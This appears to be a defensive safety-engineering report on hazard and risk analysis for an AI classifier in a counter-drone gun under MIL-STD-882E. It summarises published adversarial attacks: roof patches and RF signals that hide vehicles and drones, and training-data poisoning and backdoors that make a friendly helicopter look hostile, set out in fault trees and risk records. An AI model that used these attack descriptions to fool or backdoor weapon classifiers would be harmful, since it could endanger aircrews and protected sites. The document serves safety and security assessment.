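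Both methods require analysts to list the ways a component can go wrong. They can do this for a valve, which can stick open, stick closed or leak. But they can't list every image that a classifier will mislabel, so a single "wrong label" row has to cover a huge number of different situations. STRIDE's categories also don't fit evasion attacks well. If an enemy paints a drone to fool the classifier, the closest category is spoofing, but in ordinary computer security that means pretending to be another user or machine. Tampering doesn't fit either, because the enemy changes nothing inside the gun.

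Rows that describe a function going wrong can go straight into Task 208. They are only a starting point for Task 205, because someone still has to work out which combinations are dangerous. The risk number shouldn't go into the standard's risk matrix, because FMVEA's attack "probability" is a sum of ratings for things such as the attacker's motivation and how reachable the system is, and doesn't correspond to any of the standard's probability levels.

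### Fault trees joined to attack trees

A fault tree is a diagram with a mishap at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An attack tree has the same form, but with an attacker's goal at the top. The branches meet at gates. At an AND gate, everything directly below has to happen for the event above to happen. At an OR gate, one of the things below is enough.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys 14 ways of modelling safety and security together and finds that half of them combine fault trees with attack trees. Engineers usually build the fault tree first. Wherever an attacker could also cause one of its events, they insert an OR gate, with the accidental causes on one side and an attack tree on the other.

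The top of the tree for case 1 is an AND gate, because three things have to go wrong. Each of the three has an OR gate below it. To keep the tree small, we assume each has one accidental cause and one deliberate cause.

| Needed for the mishap (AND) | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause (OR) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier labels the helicopter as a hostile drone | Too few helicopters in the training pictures | Poisoned training data |
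| The IFF check fails to stop the shot | Broken transponder | Jammed query |
| The operator consents | Too little time to look at the target | A false warning that drones are attacking |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick one cause from each row. Engineers call each a minimal cut set, a set of causes just enough to produce the mishap. One of the eight is entirely accidental, one is entirely deliberate, and six are mixed. For example, an enemy might poison the training data, and the helicopter's transponder might happen to be broken when the gun detects the helicopter. Safety engineers who consider only accidents and testers who consider only attacks will find two of the eight between them. The best argument for joining the trees is that the joined tree also includes the six mixed sets.

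It's harder to quantify the result. In one version that Chockalingam and colleagues describe, an accidental cut set gets a probability, a deliberate one gets a rating, and a mixed one gets both. At an OR gate, analysts combine the probabilities of accidental causes but assume that an attacker will choose the most promising option.

Like other tree methods, joined trees also treat the causes at the bottom as statistically independent, as Kolb and colleagues point out. Attackers can break this assumption. An enemy inside the truck's computer could change labels and block IFF replies in a single operation. An enemy who knows that many transponders are broken could wait to use a backdoor until a helicopter without a working transponder flies past. Even without an enemy, the operator's consent isn't independent of the classifier, since he decides partly by looking at its label.

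Many of the joined trees can also show an attack causing a failure, but not a failure making an attack easier. This could easily happen with the gun. If the computer crashes and a technician reloads the classifier from an unchecked drive, an accident has given an attacker a way in. Component fault trees can represent this because they let engineers mix accidental and deliberate events anywhere. Attack-fault trees have gates for events that must happen in a certain order. These would suit a backdoor, because the attacker has to poison the classifier before presenting the trigger.

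The most difficult event to analyse in a learned component is the wrong label itself. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) divides an evasion attack into two branches under what is effectively an AND gate. One branch contains methods for generating misleading images, and analysts measure by experiment how often each method fools the classifier. The other branch contains ordinary steps, such as obtaining information about the model and putting stickers on a road sign. The paper applies these trees to three image recognition systems.

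This division would make sense for the gun too. A machine learning engineer can measure how often a painted pattern fools the classifier, but can't judge whether an enemy could get that pattern onto a friendly helicopter. The trees cover only evasion attacks, though, so engineers would have to work out the poisoning branch themselves.

The finished tree belongs in Task 205, where the standard deals with combinations of events and shared causes. The mishap at the top of the tree should come from Task 208. If engineers overlook a mishap in that task, they won't build a tree for it.

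### Starting from unsafe control actions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on a different view of accidents, in which harm comes from inadequate control and not simply from broken parts. Analysts therefore study who or what gives commands, and what information those commands depend on. For the gun, the steps would be as follows:

1. Analysts decide which losses are unacceptable. One is the death of a friendly aircrew.
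2. They identify the hazards that could lead to these losses and write a constraint for each, such as "the gun must not fire on a friendly aircraft".
3. They draw the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. The operator controls the gun by giving or withholding consent. The classifier and the IFF interrogator provide feedback through the display.
4. They go through each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe.
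5. They look for the causes of each unsafe command.

The fourth step for the operator's consent would give results like these.

| Consent | Example | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given when it should not be | The operator consents to fire on a helicopter that the display shows as a hostile drone | 1 |
| Given too early | The operator consents before the helicopter's IFF reply arrives | 1 |
| Not given when needed | The classifier doesn't label a drone as hostile, so the operator gets no prompt | 2 |
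| Given too late | The label appears when the drone has almost reached the site | 2 |

A security version called STPA-Sec adds attacks to the last step. Analysts look for deliberate as well as accidental causes of each unsafe command, using prompts such as "tampered feedback". In case 1, this leads them directly from the operator's mistaken consent to the label, and then to the training data. Another version, STPA-SafeSec, treats safety and security constraints together and maps the control diagram onto the computers and network links that carry the signals. Analysts can then see, for example, that labels and IFF replies pass through the same machine.

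An analyst can find problems this way even when no component fails. For example, the operator's early consent in the second row could kill a crew even if the classifier, the interrogator and the gun all met their specifications. This is also useful for security, because Snyder and Heitzenrater observe that a system can behave unacceptably while every component works normally if an unauthorized person controls it.

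STPA's results fit the standard's tasks well. Unsafe commands belong in Task 208, because each one is a function performed wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. The causes belong in Task 205, because most of them involve several parts of the system or the people who use it. But STPA doesn't rate risks, so engineers have to assign a severity category and a probability level afterwards.

Analysts using STPA-Sec can also miss attacks that don't affect a command. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) notes that they may overlook losses of confidentiality. For example, they might miss the theft of the gun's classifier, because the gun would keep working as before.

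With learned components, STPA has the opposite problem to a failure table. It deals well with what happens around the classifier but treats the classifier itself as a box that outputs labels. An analyst can use STPA to conclude that a wrong label is dangerous, but only tests on the classifier can show how often one occurs or how easily an enemy could cause it.

Researchers have recently applied STPA to machine learning anyway. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses it because it suits highly complex systems, can begin early in development, and takes human factors into account. The paper also describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to support the analysis. The models might help produce a longer list of possible causes, but a person who knows the gun would still have to decide which are real.

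*SAMD* (2026) is closer to the gun's problem. It presents a tool for finding ways that false data could cause harm in medical devices with learned components. False readings can mislead such a device much as a misleading image can mislead a classifier. The paper also compares earlier STPA software and finds that tools dealing with security rely heavily on manual effort and on users' existing knowledge of vulnerabilities. Safety engineers who buy such a tool for the gun will therefore still need security testers.

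### Studies that compared the methods

Torkildson and colleagues analysed a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship using FMVEA, then STPA with STPA-Sec, and then CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems). In CHASSIS, analysts describe how people will use a system and then how faults or attackers could disrupt that use.

The totals below are sums of the hours they list for each activity. The totals exclude 23 hours that the team spent identifying safeguards in the first two analyses, but the CHASSIS total includes some similar work.

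| Method | Hours | What the team analysed | What it mainly found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMVEA | 55 | One component, the onboard computer | Problems with single components |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | 82 | Four control actions, such as changing speed | Problems between components or people |
| CHASSIS | 82.5 | One use, operating the boat remotely | Problems in the order of operations |

FMVEA took the fewest hours, 55, but covered only one computer. The team also knew the boat better each time it started a new method. Torkildson and colleagues consider it difficult to compare effort directly because the methods start from such different inputs. Comparing the findings is more informative. One hazard identified with STPA was that someone could set a route and launch position while the dock was dealing with other ships. No component fails in that situation, so an analyst filling in a failure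 table could easily overlook it.

The boat was a poor test for learned components, because it was still remotely controlled and lacked the sensors and functions for tracking other objects. The team nevertheless concluded that none of the three methods would be enough for a highly intelligent system that learns. They expected STPA and CHASSIS to work better than FMVEA, because people operate such a system the same way however engineers build it. But they thought a system that keeps learning would also need continuous verification.

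*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), a second study of the same boat, added other security methods to STPA-Sec to find what it had missed. A data flow diagram, which traces where information goes, revealed five more threats, most of them related to missing encryption. Misuse cases revealed two more and attack trees one. This supports the criticism that STPA-Sec neglects information that doesn't directly control anything. A data flow diagram of the gun would probably help too, especially if it included the route that training pictures take from the supplier to the truck.

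They also concluded that analysts find more safety risks if they do the security analysis first. The evidence for this is weak. They found four more communication needs that required encryption when they started with security, but they were analysing the boat for a second time and had a more detailed diagram. They might have found the same needs if they had repeated the analysis in the original order.

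*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (2021) has a better design. Two independent teams analysed a conceptual autonomous ship, so neither could borrow the other's findings. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other used UFoI-E, which follows uncontrolled flows of information and energy. The study compared how complete each analysis was and how much effort it took, then proposed combining the two methods.

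Wider reviews have found many methods but little evidence that they work. Kolb and colleagues found no large case studies of joint analysis in literature up to 2020, although plenty exist for safety and security separately. The largest example of an attack-fault tree had 24 gates. The tree for case 1 already has four, and none of its attacks has been broken down yet. Kolb and colleagues also found no new measures for trade-offs between safety and security, and judged the interaction between the two to be "ill-understood".

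More recent work has apparently not resolved this. *From antagonisms to synergies*, a systematic review of 213 publications, reports a sharp rise in research but describes the relations between safety and security as "not yet well understood". Chockalingam and colleagues reviewed seven methods and found that all of them help analysts identify risks, but only one covers comparing those risks with set criteria and deciding what to do. A program that adopts one of the other six would still need the standard's matrix and its rules on risk acceptance.

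Snyder and Heitzenrater do at least list STPA and STPA-Sec among the methods that influence US weapons programs. They consider such methods promising, but want them refined and proven in practice before the Department writes them into policy. That seems right to me for co-engineering methods in general. No study has shown that one is best, so a program has to choose a method by how well it suits the system.

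### One merged analysis or two

The case for a single analysis is strongest when accidents and attacks combine, as in the six mixed cut sets of case 1. Separate safety and security teams can miss these combinations even if each does its own work well. *Combined Safety and Security Risk Analysis using the UFoI-E method* adds that separate standards complicate the analysis of systems that have both safety and security problems.

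A merged analysis can also expose conflicts between safety and security. Kolb and colleagues use the example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. If separate teams analyse the two risks, each may recommend a sensible change that makes the other problem worse.

In a 1999 paper quoted by Torkildson and colleagues, Eames and Moffett believed that merging safety and security analysis could leave developers with a poorer understanding of the system and prevent a thorough analysis of either. They also warned that a unified approach "might actually hide the requirements conflicts that it aims to resolve".

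One of the main attractions of merging is that it exposes conflicts between safety and security, but it can also hide them, depending on how engineers do it. Some component fault trees don't distinguish accidental events from deliberate ones, and Kolb and colleagues point out that nobody can then study the trade-offs between safety and security. Engineers can avoid this by marking each cause as accidental or deliberate, so it is an objection only to careless merging.

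The worry about thoroughness is harder to answer because few people know both how to attack a classifier and how to show that a gun is safe. If one team has to do both, it will probably do one of them badly. There are also practical reasons to keep two analyses. Details of a working attack may be too secret for most safety engineers to see, attack techniques can change much faster than the rest of the hazard analysis, and different officials accept safety risks and security risks.

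A merged analysis makes most sense for a new design that engineers can still change, when one organisation controls the whole system and the same people are allowed to see all the evidence. Two analyses are better if a program already has an approved safety analysis, if different companies do the work, or if secrecy prevents the teams from sharing their files. Two analyses are also enough when attacks and accidents are largely unrelated, which is not the case for the gun.

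A program can also merge only part of the work, and this would suit the gun best. Safety engineers and testers would draw one control structure and go through the unsafe commands together, which would cover both cases. They would then build a joined tree for case 1, where several things have to go wrong and the causes can mix. Case 2 hardly needs one, because a single missed drone can be enough. The testers would analyse each attack in detail separately and add only its effect on the gun to the joined tree.

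Torkildson and colleagues similarly suggest that analysts find hazards with STPA or CHASSIS and then use FMVEA to compare some of them. For the gun, a failure table could help engineers check individual components such as the IFF interrogator, as long as they don't treat the table's risk numbers as probabilities.

Someone has to be responsible for the shared diagram and tree, or they will soon be out of date. The safety plan could assign this job to the lead systems engineer and make updating them part of every hazard review.

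## Tracing attacks on a learned component to mishaps and their severity

The official who accepts the gun's safety risks will look at the hazard tracking system but probably not the fault tree, so everything in the tree about attacks has to go into the tracking system.

Poisoning is a causal factor and belongs under the existing hazard, next to haze and gaps in the training images. If engineers recorded it as a new hazard, the record would contain two separately rated hazards that lead to the same mishap, the death of a helicopter crew, and an official could accept both without seeing the combined risk.

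### Starting from the wrong label

The easiest place to start is the harmful output, which in case 1 is the label "hostile drone" on a friendly helicopter. Engineers work backwards from the label to list everything that could produce it, and forwards to find out what else has to happen before anyone dies. If they start from attacks instead, they will probably end up with a long list of attacks and little idea which ones could hurt somebody.

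For the backward part, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, offer a useful set of prompts. They sort the inputs that lead to wrong outputs into four kinds, which for the gun might look like this:

- Ordinary errors. The classifier mislabels a helicopter in clear view, although its training pictures included many like it.
- Novelty. The object fits none of the classifier's categories, such as a paraglider if nobody thought to include one.
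- Distributional shift. The object is familiar but looks different from the training pictures, because of haze, a faulty camera or a load hanging under the helicopter.
- Adversarial inputs. Someone has altered what the sensors receive in order to cause an error.

They also mention causes that arise during development, such as wrong labels in the training data and inadequate testing. Poisoning belongs with these.

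Engineers can find many of the attacks by asking whether someone could bring about each accidental cause on purpose. For example, an attacker could use smoke to imitate haze, or bribe a labeller to mislabel training data.

The forward part follows the signal from the sensors through the classifier and the display to the operator. Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) uses a similar picture, with the AI models in a loop of commands, software, a human operator and moving machinery. It marks adversarial patches and poisoned training data as attacks on that loop.

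An attack can also cause a failure without producing a wrong label. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), adversarial inputs can make the software that follows a moving object lock onto the wrong target, and a single altered video frame can start a drift that grows over time. If a hostile drone flew close to a helicopter, the gun's tracker could attach the drone's correct label to the helicopter. The survey also criticises research in this area for measuring detection errors without modelling how they affect what the aircraft does, so engineers working on the gun will have to do most of the forward tracing themselves.

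The operator's role needs particular care, because it is easy to write "operator must consent" in the record and count it as a safeguard. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cite a large literature showing that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They lose track of the system's mode, come to depend on the system, tire of alarms, and get out of practice. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) add that short decision times make failures more likely. The record should therefore specify what the operator could see that would make him refuse. If the display shows only the label, he has no reason to refuse. If it also shows the camera picture, he may recognise a helicopter, but not necessarily in haze or with three seconds to decide.

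### Lists of causes from the Navy and its postgraduate school

Several authors at the Naval Postgraduate School and in the Navy have written lists that help with the backward tracing, and many of them draw on Bonnie Johnson's work. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) reproduces 31 of her root causes in eight groups.

| Group | Root causes | Example |
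| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 7 | No examples of unusual situations |
| Validation of the data | 4 | Poor collection methods |
| Learning algorithm | 4 | Overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on new data |
| Data met in operation | 3 | A type of data that the system cannot handle |
| Operational complexity | 2 | Events move too fast for the people and the machine |
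| Operator trust | 4 | Overreliance on the system |
| Operator error | 3 | Accidental or intentional misuse |
| Adversarial attacks | 4 | Deception |

The four adversarial causes are hacking, deception, inserting false or corrupt data, and gaining control of the system. Poisoning could fit under inserting false data or under "corruption in the training datasets", which is in the training data group, so a safety engineer and a security tester could each assume that the other has dealt with it.

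Green's version lists adversarial attacks last among the causes that arise after deployment. An analyst who follows that list literally will look for attacks only once the gun is in the field, which is too late to prevent most poisoning.

Nagy and Miller also list ways an AI system can fail, in three categories: faulty recommendations, problems between people and the machine, and attacks on the system. The first and third overlap because a faulty recommendation is an effect and an attack is a cause. For example, a poisoned classifier that labels a helicopter as a drone fits both categories. This is another reason to start the record from the output and list the causes underneath.

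The number of combinations can become unmanageable. Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 causes by at least 15 functions of a weapon, such as storage, navigation and target identification, and get 465 combinations to assess. Their table lists only 13 functions, which would make 403. The gun has far fewer combinations to assess because it uses a learned component for only one function.

One example shows how closely accidents and attacks can be related. A ship's crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download is interrupted several times, but the crew believes the file is good because of a fault with the checksums that should reveal the damage. The damage here is accidental, but an enemy could exploit the same faulty check to deliver a poisoned file.

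Kroll and Berzins, also at the school, put data poisoning and manipulation of the model under security and the supply chain, separately from bias and from problems between people and machines. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) come closest to the gun example in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project that Johnson supervised. They drew one tree of failures in which problems with training data lead to an attack on non-hostiles, and another for an incoming hostile attack. These correspond roughly to cases 1 and 2. However, they assessed the failures with NIST's Risk Management Framework, so a program can't copy their ratings directly into a record under MIL-STD-882E.

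### Experiments that hid an object

A checklist doesn't show engineers which attacks work. The best recent evidence is about attacks that hide something from a detector, as an enemy would want to do in case 2.

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev et al., 2025) describes an attack on systems that detect drones by their radio signals. Such a system converts the signals into an image, and a learned component finds the pattern of each type of drone. The attacker transmits an additional signal designed to hide one type. The researchers tested this over the air with five detectors, placing a drone three, five and seven metres from the antenna. The detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the drone's signals without the attack, and between 71.5% and 100% with it. During the attack, they never missed more than 18.3% of the signals from other drones, so an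 operator might not notice that anything was wrong.

The researchers designed this signal using their own models instead of the detectors they attacked. These models were of the same five kinds, but the researchers had trained them on separate recordings. In simulations, they also compared different levels of access. The detectors normally scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the drone in average precision, a measure of detection quality on which 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.08 or less when the attacker had full access to the detector, but only to between 0.33 and 0.64 when the attacker had no model of the same kind. Random noise had almost no effect, so the attack did not work merely by drowning out the drone.

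These results are impressive, but the test conditions were easy. The drones were switched on but idle, in an office, at fixed distances, whereas an enemy drone approaching a real site would be moving and much farther away. The over-the-air figures also cover only one model of drone. In a simulated attack with another drone model, two of the five detectors still scored 0.90 and 0.92.

Attacks on camera images more closely resemble an attack on the gun's classifier. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested a detector that finds cars in pictures from a fixed camera high above a street. The attacker puts a printed patch on the roof of his own car to hide the car from the detector. The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car is present. A common threshold for detection is 0.5.

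| Patch on the roof | Detector not trained on this street | Detector also trained on this street |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Printed, designed with the detector not trained on this street | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Simulated, designed with the same detector | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Simulated, designed with the detector trained on this street | – | 0.14 |

The printed patch worked even though the attacker had no access to the detector trained on this street. He needed only an earlier version, of a kind that is often freely available, and some suitable pictures. Wang and colleagues made this easier by assuming he had the same pictures as the defender. The street-trained detector's confidence also varied a lot from picture to picture, so it would still have found the car some of the time. When Wang and colleagues simulated a patch designed for one detector against a much smaller detector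 of a different type, confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, so an enemy who guesses wrong about the model may achieve little.

The same experiments suggest that ordinary causes can degrade a detector as much as an attack can. Before the smaller detector was trained on any pictures of the street, its average confidence was 0.12 even with no patch on any car. If a program moved the gun to a new kind of site without retraining the classifier, the classifier could conceivably miss as many drones as if an enemy had painted them.

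*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) supports a similar point. In simulations with full access to the detector, a designed roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 6.0%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20.0%, so about 36 of the 50 percentage points lost did not require a designed patch. The design mattered more on the paper's other measure, the reduction in the detector's confidence, which was 73% with the designed patch and 29% with the random one. For a safety engineer, the random patch represents an accidental cause, since a tarpaulin on a roof or mud on a drone might have a similar effect with no enemy involved.

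Simulations can also be misleading about which attack works best. In simulation, Woo and Lee found that strips placed around the car worked better than a roof patch, reducing confidence by up to 86%. They also reprint results from a physical test by Du and colleagues in 2022, which used printed patches on a real street and a camera about 40 metres up. In that test, confidence fell to 43% to 75% of its normal level with the strips, and to 20% to 34% with roof patches. Engineers should therefore note in the record whether a success rate comes from a simulation or a physical test.

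### Making a friendly aircraft look hostile

Case 1 requires the opposite error, and the evidence for it is weaker. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Alhajjar, of the US Military Academy, warns that an autonomous weapon might misidentify friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones. He offers this as an illustration and doesn't report an experiment. Wang and colleagues, Woo and Lee, and Gazit and colleagues all tested an attacker who hides his own vehicle or drone, so their success rates can't be used for case 1.

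Poisoning suits case 1 better than evasion, because an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the wrong label in advance. *DETOUR* (2026) describes getting the detector to output such a chosen label as the typical aim of backdoor attacks on object detectors. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that early work achieved very high success rates by altering a modest fraction of the training images, without reducing accuracy on clean ones. The trigger can also be a physical object. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that earlier researchers used a T-shirt, but it considers research on backdoors in object detection still at an early stage.

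A backdoor could also mislead the operator. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) describes poisoning intended to make a detector report many nonexistent objects whenever the trigger appears. On the gun's display, this would look like a drone attack. Such a false warning is one of the causes in the fault tree for the operator's consent, so an enemy who could poison the training data might bring about two of the three conditions for case 1.

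All this depends on access to the training data, but an enemy may not have to break into a computer to get it. The National Academies, in a study of AI for the US Air Force, describe camouflage, concealment and deception as possible ways to poison training data and labels. They also warn of backdoors that leave the training labels unchanged, so a check for wrong labels would not reveal them. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) adds that attackers can poison training data during system updates. If a program retrains the gun's classifier on recordings from the field, an enemy can add to the training set by flying past the truck.

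### A filled-in record for case 1

In all three entries below, the hazard is that the gun can fire on a friendly aircraft that the classifier has labelled a hostile drone. The mishap is that the gun shoots down a friendly helicopter and kills the crew.

| | Ordinary error | Evasion | Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal factor | The training pictures include too few helicopters | An enemy alters how the helicopter appears to the sensors | An enemy has planted a backdoor through the training pictures |
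| Nearest entry in Johnson's list | Lack of rare examples | Deception | Corruption in the training datasets, or inserting false data |
| Access the enemy needs | None | The helicopter itself or a position near its route, and some knowledge of the classifier | Training data or a supplier, and later a way to present the trigger |
| Harmful output | The label "hostile drone" | The label "hostile drone" | The label "hostile drone" |
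| Why the IFF check does not stop the shot | The helicopter's transponder is broken | The enemy jams the query | The helicopter's transponder is broken |
| Why the operator consents | He has too little time to look at the target | A false warning says that drones are attacking | He has too little time to look at the target |
| Evidence | The program's own tests on helicopters | Experiments that hid cars and drones, so only indirect | Backdoors that changed labels in image tests, but not on this gun |
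| Severity category | Catastrophic (1) | Catastrophic (1) | Catastrophic (1) |
| Probability level | Not yet assigned | Not yet assigned | Not yet assigned |

Each column describes only one route to the mishap, and the fault tree contains the others. Adding evasion to the record gives the wrong label three possible causes instead of two, so the number of minimal cut sets rises from 8 to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. One set is entirely accidental, two are entirely deliberate, and nine are mixed. The poisoning column describes a mixed set, because the enemy plants the backdoor but the transponder breaks by chance.

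Overall accuracy is weak evidence of how often ordinary errors would lead to case 1. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone research, cites one system with 92.4% accuracy at telling three types of drone apart and another with about 81.4% on a task with four classes. Neither figure measures how often a system would mistake a helicopter for a drone. Nagy and Miller treat an algorithm that is right 90% of the time as having a 10% likelihood of identifying a hospital or church as the target, but some of its errors would instead make it miss a real missile launcher. For the gun, calling a helicopter a drone leads to case 1 and calling a drone a bird leads to case 2, so the program needs a separate error rate for each.

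The row on evidence also makes it easier to update the record. Suppose a researcher shows that a painted pattern can make a classifier mistake one aircraft for another. The evasion column then has direct instead of indirect evidence, and the program has a reason to review the entry. A reference number in the entry can point authorised readers to the details in the security testers' restricted file.

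A record for case 2 would be shorter, because the harmful output is a missing or late label and nothing else has to go wrong. The experiments on hiding objects are also more direct evidence for this case, although they used cars and idle drones.

### Severity follows from the mishap

All three entries are Catastrophic because each ends in the death of the crew, and one death is enough for the top category. Severity doesn't depend on the cause, so a backdoor that may have taken years to prepare is rated the same as an accidental gap in the training pictures. Johnson (2022) also starts from consequences. Her slides divide AI systems into two types, depending on whether their predictions support decisions that can profoundly affect people's lives. The gun clearly belongs to the type for which she considers safety paramount.

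An attack's difficulty affects its chance of success, so it belongs in the probability estimate, even though security testers may want to give an easy, reliable attack a higher severity than a difficult one. The same attack can still lead to mishaps of different severity. If an enemy fools the classifier into hiding a drone from the gun, the mishap is Critical if the drone destroys a $2M radar with nobody nearby, and Catastrophic if it kills one person.

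The severity table works less well when there is an enemy, partly because the top category has no upper limit. This is also a weakness for accidents, but haze affects whichever helicopter happens to be flying, while an enemy with a backdoor can let a helicopter with two people aboard pass and wait for one with twenty. Both losses belong in the top category, so the official who accepts the risk cannot tell from the category that the enemy can choose the worse one.

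In the lower categories, a severity rating can be wrong because the enemy chooses when to attack. Suppose the site has a storage building worth $500K that is usually empty. Engineers who consider only accidents might assume that nobody is inside when a drone gets through, and rate the mishap Marginal. But an enemy who watches the site can strike while people are loading a truck there. Severity in the table depends on what a mishap could result in, so for a deliberate cause engineers should assume the worst moment that an enemy could realistically choose.

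An enemy may also be able to attack many guns at once, because every gun of this type would normally run a copy of the same classifier. An ordinary flaw is in every copy too, but the haze or unusual helicopter that exposes it will usually appear at different sites on different days. An enemy who has poisoned the shared model can try to present the trigger at several sites on the same night. The standard defines a mishap as an event or series of events, so a program could record the whole attack as a single mishap. Its severity would still be Catastrophic, the same as for the loss of one helicopter. The probability levels have separate wording for a fleet, but they describe how often mishaps happen, not whether they happen together.

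A program can partly address this by adding to the record the largest number of people that one attack could plausibly kill and the number of guns that run the same model. These numbers would not change the risk level, but the risk acceptance authority and the user representative would see them before signing. A program could also ask for formal approval of a tailored table that splits the top category by number of deaths. The gun's ratings would then reflect the difference, but they would be harder to compare with those of other weapons.

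## Assigning a probability when the cause is deliberate

The record for case 1 still has no probability levels. Engineers should start with the level for ordinary errors, which is fairly easy to calculate. The calculation relies on assumptions that an enemy can break, so the levels for attacks are much harder to assign.

### Case 1 without an enemy

An appendix to MIL-STD-882E contains example figures for the probability levels. The Department of Defense offers them as guidance only.

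| Probability level | Example probability of a mishap |
| --- | --- |
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | At least 1 in 100 (10⁻²) but under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | At least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) but under 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | At least 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) but under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | Under 1 in 1 million |

Each figure is the expected number of mishaps during a stated exposure, such as the life of one item, a number of missile firings or some years of service.

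Suppose that each time the gun tracks a friendly helicopter, the classifier labels it a hostile drone with probability 10⁻³, the IFF check fails to stop the shot with probability 10⁻³, and the operator wrongly consents with probability 10⁻². The mishap needs all three, so its probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per track. If the gun tracks 5,000 friendly helicopters over its life, the lifetime probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000. That probability is Remote, and since the mishap is Catastrophic, the risk is Serious.

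The result depends heavily on the exposure. For a single track, the same mishap is Improbable and the risk is Medium. For a fleet of 40 guns, the probability is 2 × 10⁻³, which makes the mishap Occasional and the risk High. The Department requires programs to document their numerical definitions of probability, and this example uses the life of one gun throughout.

The figures also don't match the standard's words well. A mishap with a 1 in 500 chance of happening in a gun's life is Occasional by the figures, but few people would call it likely to happen at some time. This matters for attacks, because the Department tells programs that have no data on rates to rely on the words.

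Nobody could check the figure of 10⁻⁸ by testing the whole gun. To be 95% confident that the true figure is no higher, testers would need about 300 million helicopter tracks without a wrong shot, which is the number that 60,000 guns would encounter in their service lives. Checking the classifier's 10⁻³ with the same confidence would take only about 3,000 tracks without an error. So engineers test the safeguards separately and multiply the results, which is only correct if the safeguards fail independently.

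Even with no enemy involved, haze can make the safeguards fail together, because it makes the classifier more likely to be wrong and gives the operator a worse picture at the same moment. Suppose that when the other two safeguards have failed, the operator wrongly consents 20% of the time instead of 1%. The probability over the gun's life then rises to 10⁻³ and the risk to High.

### Why attacks have no stable rate

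An enemy deliberately makes safeguards fail together. This also makes the other half of the calculation, multiplying by 5,000 tracks, less reliable. That step assumes the average risk per track stays about the same from year to year, which is reasonable for broken transponders. But a gun might face no attacks in ten years of peace and then several on the first night of a war. If the first attack works, the enemy will probably repeat it, and if the program fixes the weakness, the attacks may stop.

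*Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) makes a similar argument about railways. Targeted attacks aren't random, and past data are a poor guide because the threat can change as soon as someone discovers a new vulnerability. Reed and McEvilley add that analysts often have too little threat data, or poor data, and can't be sure of an adversary's methods, timing or objectives.

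Analysts can sometimes find a rate for deliberate acts. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) estimates how likely it is that a person with access to a weapon system is a spy. It starts from a study that found 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information between 1985 and 2017, in a military and civilian workforce that shrank from about 3.1 million to 2.1 million. This gives about one in a million per person, or one in 100,000 if nine out of ten spies are never caught.

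Bryant doesn't say what period this probability covers, but his figures produce one in a million only if it is an annual rate. At that rate, if 50 people handle the gun's training data for ten years, the chance that one of them is such an insider is about 50 × 10 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.5%.

That is better than no figure, but Bryant has to assume that the threat is the same for everyone. An enemy who wants to poison this particular classifier will approach those 50 people rather than recruit at random from two million. The cases in the study also involved taking information, which is not the same as tampering with it.

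### Separating the attempt from its success

Bryant more usefully suggests that intelligence experts judge whether an adversary will attempt an attack, and that engineers and testers separately judge whether it would succeed, much as survivability engineers estimate the probability that a weapon hits its target. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) makes a similar division. It acknowledges that a person's decision to launch a specific attack is not primarily a matter of probability, but still treats the overall probability as the chance that a problem arises multiplied by the chance that it can affect the system.

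For the gun, the second factor is the conditional mishap probability, the probability of a mishap if an enemy attempts an attack. Suppose an enemy has poisoned the classifier, presents the trigger as a helicopter approaches, jams the IFF query and sends the operator a false warning of a drone attack. For that one track, the classifier is wrong with probability 0.5, the IFF check fails with probability 0.5, and the operator wrongly consents with probability 0.1. The conditional mishap probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, or 1 in 40.

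One attacked track is therefore as dangerous as 2.5 million ordinary ones, 500 times as many as a gun meets in its life. The figure of 0.025 may be too low, because it assumes that the three parts of the attack succeed or fail independently. If one break-in both changed the label and blocked the IFF reply, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

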